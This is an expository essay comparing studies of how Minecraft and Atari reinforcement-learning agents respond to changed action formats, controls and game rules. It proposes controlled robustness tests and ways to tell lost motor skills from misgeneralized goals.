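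They also describe the entries that did well in the 2020 final as "robust to domain-shift", meaning to changes in the environment. This is true of the training programs, but each program trained a new agent from scratch with the new code and textures, so no trained agent had to use a code it had never seen. Teams' scores didn't consistently fall in the final. In 2021, X3 and WinOrGoHome scored higher and zhongguodui slightly lower, although teams could revise their programs between rounds.

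If an agent were moved to a new code without retraining, it would almost certainly fail, because its stored centres would decode into arbitrary actions. This would be an extreme case of transfer sensitivity, and we would learn little from it about how the agent handles smaller changes, such as a slower camera.

Directly measuring how much hiding the actions lowers scores would also require a different experiment. SEIHAI could be trained once with hidden actions and once with readable ones, with the same 8 million steps and ban on hand-written behaviour. If the two versions scored about the same, hiding the actions would matter mainly because it stops designers from using what they know. None of the competition papers reports this comparison.

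## Tests that change the controls and hold the rest fixed

In 2025, a group at Peking University trained copies of a single network to play Minecraft through different action formats, which came fairly close to a matched comparison of action spaces. Those experiments measure training sensitivity. The closest controlled evidence on transfer sensitivity comes from Atari games.

### One network, five action formats

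Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *OpenHA*, started every agent from the same seven-billion-parameter network, which takes images and text and had already learned to answer questions about Minecraft. Each agent then learned from the human play recorded for VPT, with the actions in one of five formats:

- Motion: a phrase such as "go forward, turn left".
- Skill: a short instruction such as "chop down trees".
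- Grounding: a verb, an object and its position on the screen, such as "mine" with an oak log at pixel (100, 200).
- Latent: one of 15,000 codes that another network learned by compressing sequences of key presses.
- Text: the key presses and mouse movements themselves, written out.

A text agent's output goes straight to the game. The other agents need a smaller network, the decoder, to turn their output into key presses and mouse movements. The experiment varies how a policy represents its actions while the interface stays the same, as with VPT's two encodings.

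Wang and colleagues tested the agents on more than 800 tasks, at least three times each, in worlds the agents had never seen. The table gives the average success rates.

| Format | Exploring and mining | Crafting in menus | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 27.4% | 0% | 4.3% |
| Skill | 11.3% | 6.3% | 6.5% |
| Grounding | 37.1% | 6.7% | 26.5% |
| Latent | 24.4% | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| Text | 27.0% | 25.8% | 10.0% |

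The format matters a great deal, but no format is best at everything. Wang and colleagues say the motion agent failed at crafting because "turn left" can't specify a slot in a menu. Success also varied widely between tasks within a category. The motion agent killed a sheep in nearly every attempt despite averaging 4.3% in combat, and the skill agent chopped down trees in 95% of attempts despite having the lowest mining average.

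The agents differ in more than their formats. Wang and colleagues gave the four agents with decoders equal amounts of action data, but they trained each decoder separately, following its original design. The skill agent might do badly because of a weak decoder rather than the instruction format. The text agent has no decoder, and it processed more than twice as much training data.

In a second experiment, which does not use the decoders, Wang and colleagues trained one agent, also called OpenHA, on the text, motion and grounding formats together. When asked for motion or grounding, the agent writes that description and then writes the keys itself.

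| Format requested from OpenHA | Exploring and mining | Crafting in menus | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 27.5% | 32.5% | 31.9% |
| Motion, then text | 24.8% | 29.5% | 25.6% |
| Grounding, then text | 30.1% | 35.1% | 29.8% |

Within each kind of task, the scores now differ by at most 6.3 percentage points. Crafting works about as well with the motion format as with the others, so most of the motion agent's difficulty seems to have come from having no exact mouse movement after the phrase. The same network played in all three formats, but it was also trained on all three, so these results don't show that it could handle a format it had never seen.

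### The same comparison after reinforcement learning

*Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, adds a stage of reinforcement learning on 30 tasks. It compares CrossHA, an agent that can choose a different format at every step, with agents restricted to one format. The last four columns of the table cover tasks outside the 30.

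| Agent | Training tasks | Other tasks: mining | Combat | Crafting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and mouse | 70.1% | 28.9% | 28.4% | 69.8% | 42.4% |
| Grounding | 52.6% | 27.2% | 33.9% | 57.2% | 39.4% |
| Motion | 61.9% | 41.5% | 26.8% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| CrossHA | 68.8% | 40.0% | 28.4% | 78.8% | 49.1% |

The average scores for the three single formats are within 3.3 points of each other, but the motion agent is about 13 points better at mining than the keys-and-mouse agent and 21 points worse at crafting. These differences largely cancel out in the averages, so a single number for training sensitivity would depend on how many crafting tasks the benchmark contained.

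There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. He and colleagues subtracted a small penalty for every token (roughly, every word) the agent wrote, which may have penalized the wordier formats more. They also report two different combat scores for CrossHA on the wider set of tasks, 28.4% and 45.1%, although the mining and crafting scores match. With the higher combat score, CrossHA's average would be 54.6%.

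Neither experiment changed the game's timing, mouse sensitivity or breaking speed. They say nothing direct about whether DreamerV3 needed fast-breaking blocks.

### Frozen policies in Minecraft

Nobody seems to have published a test that changes the controls of VPT or a later Minecraft agent without further training, though one could be in an appendix or under another name. The usual benchmarks hold fixed the settings that such a test would vary. *MCU* (2023), for example, fixes the display at 20 frames a second to match the game's clock, whereas a human player's display typically runs at 60 to 100. In *JARVIS-VLA*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored their own agent, VPT and STEVE-1 (a version of VPT that follows written instructions) with the same human controls.

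A little arithmetic suggests what to expect from a changed mouse. Suppose the crosshair is *e* degrees away from a tree, and on each tick the policy tries to remove a fraction *c* of the error. If the mouse now turns the view *k* times as far as it did in training, the error after one tick is

(1 − *ck*) *e*.

The aim settles on the tree if *ck* is between 0 and 2. If the sensitivity were doubled, a policy that normally removes half the error per tick would aim better, because it would land on the tree in one tick, but a policy that normally removes the whole error would swing from one side of the tree to the other forever. Reversing the axis makes *k* negative, and the error then grows no matter what fraction of it the policy tries to remove.

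Delay has a similar effect. If the policy sees the game one tick late, the error follows *e*ₜ₊₁ = *e*ₜ − *ck* *e*ₜ₋₁, which settles only if *ck* is between 0 and 1. With this delay, the fast policy never settles even at its usual sensitivity, while the cautious one still does. JARVIS-VLA might be especially vulnerable because it predicts a group of upcoming actions from one view of the game. If it carries out the whole group before getting a new view, it can't correct a turn that has gone too far until the group ends.

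Real policies don't correct a constant fraction of the error, so someone has to run the test. VPT's full agent would suit it, since it makes an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, which leaves room for a fall at almost every milestone. The researcher would make one change at a time:

| Change | Settings | Likely first problem |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse sensitivity | half, double | aiming, and hitting menu slots |
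| Vertical mouse axis | reversed | looking up and down, and menus |
| Delay | 1 tick, 4 ticks | aiming, but not holding attack |
| Dropped input | 1% or 5% of ticks | breaking logs |
| Buttons | attack and use swapped | getting any log at all |
| Control frequency | each choice lasts 2 ticks | small cursor movements |
| Time to break a block | a tenth, half, double | letting go too early, or too late |

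Including the unchanged game, there are 13 settings. Each should use the same 300 or so world seeds, the numbers from which Minecraft generates its worlds, so that every episode with changed controls can be compared with one in the same world with ordinary controls. Even without that pairing, 300 episodes per setting would be enough to detect a fall in success rate from 80% to 70% about four times in five. At ten minutes an episode, the whole test would take 650 hours of game time, less than 0.3% of the game time used in VPT's reinforcement learning.

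The results should give the success rate at each milestone among the episodes that reached the previous one. Otherwise, an agent that often fails to collect logs would also appear to be bad at every later milestone.

Some of the drops in success would be unavoidable. If the game ignores the button on a random 1% of ticks, a player who never releases it completes a 60-tick hold only 55% of the time. At 5%, the expected time to break a log rises from 3 seconds to about 21. Training a policy under each change from the start would show roughly how much success remains possible.

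The researcher would next retrain the policy briefly, letting it practise with the new controls for 1, 10 and 100 hours and testing it after each. An agent that recovers within an hour has kept most of what it knew. The design of *Mouse Sensitivity Effects in First-Person Targeting Tasks* (2022), an experiment on competitive players of shooting games, suggests one more step. The players used their preferred sensitivity in the first and last sessions, and six fixed settings over a 32-fold range in between. Comparing the first and last sessions tests the players' common belief that frequent changes spoil their muscle memory. The researcher should likewise test the retrained agent on its original controls at the end, to check whether retraining made it worse at using them.

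DreamerV3 allows an even simpler test. A researcher could put the trained agent in front of a log that breaks at ordinary speed and record its probability of attacking on each tick. The agent could break logs fairly easily if that probability stayed near its maximum of 0.99, but it would nearly always stop attacking too soon if the probability dropped to 0.9 after the first tick.

### Atari agents trained with unreliable controls

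In *STORI*, Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025) altered four Atari games and trained DreamerV3 on each version from scratch. In one version of each game, the environment replaced the agent's action with a random one 30% of the time. In another, they changed a rule. The table gives average scores, with the spread over three training runs.

| Game | Unchanged | 30% random actions | Changed rule | What the rule does |
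|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 61 ± 42 | 8.7 ± 0.3 | 14 ± 3 | a quarter of hits on blocks don't count |
| Boxing | 84 ± 2 | 39 ± 7 | 43 ± 32 | the boxers sometimes swap colours |
| Gopher | 3,235 ± 444 | 1,137 ± 57 | 11,334 ± 14,761 | 30% of attempts to fill a hole fail |
| Bank Heist | 562 ± 321 | 198 ± 21 | 664 ± 588 | the robber occasionally jumps to another city |

Random actions lowered the score in all four games, by 53% to 86%. Barsainyan and colleagues attribute the difference between Breakout and Boxing to how forgiving the games are. One wrong movement in Breakout can lose the ball, whereas a boxer can step back and try again, and many of Boxing's 18 actions do similar things.

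These agents could adapt to the fault during training, so the falls in score reflect how sensitive training is to it. Some of the loss was also unavoidable, because even a perfect player would miss some balls if the paddle moved at random. Each run was short, at 100,000 training steps, a thousandth of the number DreamerV3 used in Minecraft.

Random actions in Minecraft could barely affect DreamerV3 or make it fail completely, depending almost entirely on the break-speed multiplier, which sets how fast blocks break. If 30% of actions were replaced with random choices from DreamerV3's list of 25, an agent that always chose attack would carry it out on 0.7 + 0.3 / 25 = 71.2% of ticks. If one attack breaks a log, the expected wait would rise from 1 tick to 1.4. At ordinary speed, where a log takes 60 attacks in a row, it would rise from 60 ticks to about 2.5 billion, or almost four years of play.

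Scores under the rule changes can be hard to interpret. DreamerV3's average in Gopher more than tripled, which Barsainyan and colleagues attribute to a quirk in how the modified game cancels rewards. In Breakout, ignoring a quarter of the hits should lower the score by about a quarter even if the agent plays exactly as before. The score of STORM, another agent with a world model, fell from 24 to 16, close to the 18 expected from the rule change alone. DreamerV3's score fell far more, but its results in the original game, which averaged 61, varied so much between runs that the size of the drop is uncertain.

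### Atari agents tested without retraining

In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a set of Atari games in a form that is easy to edit. They trained PPO agents on 15 of the games for 10 million steps, froze them, and tested them on modified versions. Scores fell under most of the modifications, including some that made the game simpler. In several games, agents failed when only the look of objects changed and the gameplay stayed the same.

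They measure the change with

((*S*′ − *R*′) − (*S* − *R*)) / |*S* − *R*|,

where *S* is the agent's score and *R* is that of an agent acting at random, and the primes mark the modified game. Zero means no change. At −1, the agent has lost its whole advantage over random play.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) also had people play some of the modified games, because a modification that looks easy to its designer could still be hard to play. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

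| Game | Random play | People |
|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 1.6 | 115 (46–220) |
| Amidar, "paint roller player" | 1.3 | 360 (52–930) |
| Asterix | 219 | 1,358 (458–2,462) |
| Asterix, "obelix" | 2,063 | 20,384 (4,624–39,712) |
| Bank Heist | 13 | 269 (98–506) |
| Bank Heist, "two police cars" | 0 | 242 (72–470) |

People did about as well or better in the modified games, though the intervals are wide. The JAXtari paper says the 2025 study found that trained agents can fail on variants that are easier for people. Such failures are much stronger evidence of brittleness than a drop in the agent's score alone.

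The Asterix scores also show a weakness in the measure. By the formula, people improved by a factor of 15 over their original advantage. But random play also scored nine times as much, so the modified game evidently awards far more points. If every score had grown by that ratio, the formula would have given +8.4 with no change in anyone's play. Halving every score would likewise give −0.5.

It's reasonable to guess that changed controls would affect Minecraft agents in the same direction as Atari agents, but the Atari results aren't a good basis for guessing the size of the effect. VPT and DreamerV3 each trained with one mouse or camera setting and one breaking speed, so their training didn't reward coping with others. But Minecraft agents train in a new world every episode, which should make them less dependent on one exact scene than an Atari agent that sees the same screens repeatedly.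 Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues add that small differences between simulators prevent them from directly transferring a trained policy from the original Atari games to their rebuilt versions. Transferring a policy between MineRL 0.4 and 1.0, which use different versions of Minecraft, could run into the same problem.

### From a lower score to a brittle agent

People who call an agent brittle because it failed a modified test are relying on an argument with several steps:

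1. The agent could do the task before the change.
2. The task is still feasible, and the score still measures success at it.
3. The agent now scores much lower.
4. An agent that had really learned the task would have coped.
5. So this agent had learned only habits that fit one set of controls.

An agent must succeed often enough with the original controls for a drop to be measurable. DreamerV3 finds a diamond in 0.4% of episodes, and an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.2% would require about 12,000 episodes per setting. Collecting logs or crafting wooden pickaxes would make a better test because success is more common.

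Feasibility fails surprisingly often, because random actions and dropped inputs hurt every player, and a new rule can change what a point is worth. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues acknowledge that some modifications change the objective or the best way to play. One of their versions of the game Alien punishes the player for killing enemies, so an agent trained to kill them would score badly even if it played exactly as it had learned to.

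The weakest step in the argument is the claim that an agent that really understood the task would have succeeded with the changed controls. Knowing what to do is different from being able to do it with a particular mouse. The claim also relies on a comparison with people, who keep learning during the test. A frozen agent can't change its weights, and although VPT and DreamerV3 have a memory within each episode, their training never rewarded using it to work out how an unfamiliar mouse behaves. A fairer comparison would use people's first minute with the new controls, or give the agent some practice too. People also know the goal because someone has told them or because they have played similar games.

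Even when an agent clearly performs worse in a fair test, the result doesn't show why. There are at least three possible explanations. The agent may have lost a motor skill, such as keeping the crosshair on a block. It may be predicting the effects of its actions wrongly. Or it may never have had a goal that could persist after the controls changed, only a set of responses to familiar images.

Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways an agent can fail in an unfamiliar situation. It may stop acting competently, which is a failure of capability, or competently pursue the wrong thing, which is a failure of its goal. They trained an agent on a platform game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran skilfully past it to the end.

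Changing the mouse controls doesn't reveal that kind of failure very well, because the coin stays where it was. An agent pursuing the coin and one pursuing the end of the level would still need to take the same route, and a clumsy agent would fail at both goals. To find out what an agent is pursuing, a researcher has to separate the goal from whatever usually accompanies it. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues describe a test that does this by removing the monkeys from Kangaroo, a game in which the player climbs ladders to rescue a baby and can punch monkeys on the way. An agent whose goal is to climb should keep climbing, while one that has learned only to punch has nothing left to do. The route is more informative than the score, which falls for both agents when there are no monkeys to punch.

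### Separating lost skills from lost goals

In Minecraft, the agent's behaviour after a change of controls would give some clues.

| What the agent has lost | What it would probably do | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| A motor skill | head for the right block, then miss it or let go | a script that takes over the aiming |
| Correct predictions | repeat an action that no longer has its old effect | retraining only the part that links actions to effects |
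| Any lasting goal | move about smoothly without working towards the next item | neither of these |

Scripting the aim is the easiest test to try. If the agent goes on to make a stone pickaxe once a script keeps the crosshair steady, it had not lost the ability to use the stone.

A large prediction error can accompany either a good score or a bad one. Barsainyan and colleagues tested agents on a version of Bank Heist that switches every 600 steps between the normal display and one that hides the city blocks in 75% of frames. After the switch, DreamerV3's prediction error rose about sevenfold and STORM's about fivefold. Yet DreamerV3 scored higher in this version than in the ordinary one (683 against 562), while STORM's score fell from 1,016 to 268. The switch changed what the agents saw, not what their actions did, so this result is only a rough guide to how agents would respond to changed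 mouse controls.

Mirror would make the separation cleaner because its video planner is separate from the second network, which chooses the actions. After changing the mouse, a researcher could check whether the planned videos still lead to the tree, then freeze the planner and retrain only the second network. If the agent recovered, the drop in performance must have come from the link between actions and effects. Retraining might not take long. Ryu and colleagues report that, on tasks such as finding a cave, a second network trained from scratch needed only five hours of play to beat agents that had learned from recorded key presses.

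Agents that follow written instructions allow another test. A researcher could put JARVIS-VLA between a tree and a sheep, reverse the mouse controls, and ask for wood in half the episodes and for the sheep in the other half. If its first movements differ between the two requests, the instruction still guides what it does, even if it aims badly. VPT's diamond agent and DreamerV3 don't take instructions, so the researcher would have to vary their inventories instead. An agent that already has a stone pickaxe should treat iron ore differently from one that has no pickaxe.

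The most informative change might be one that blocks the agent's usual method but leaves another that works. Suppose the game ignores every attempt to turn left. The agent can still face a tree 90 degrees to its left by turning 270 degrees to the right. If a frozen agent began doing this soon after its usual turn stopped working, and did it far more often than it would by chance, this would be good evidence of a goal that had survived the change. Failure would be much harder to interpret, because the agent might still be trying to reach the tree but not have noticed that left turns no longer worked.
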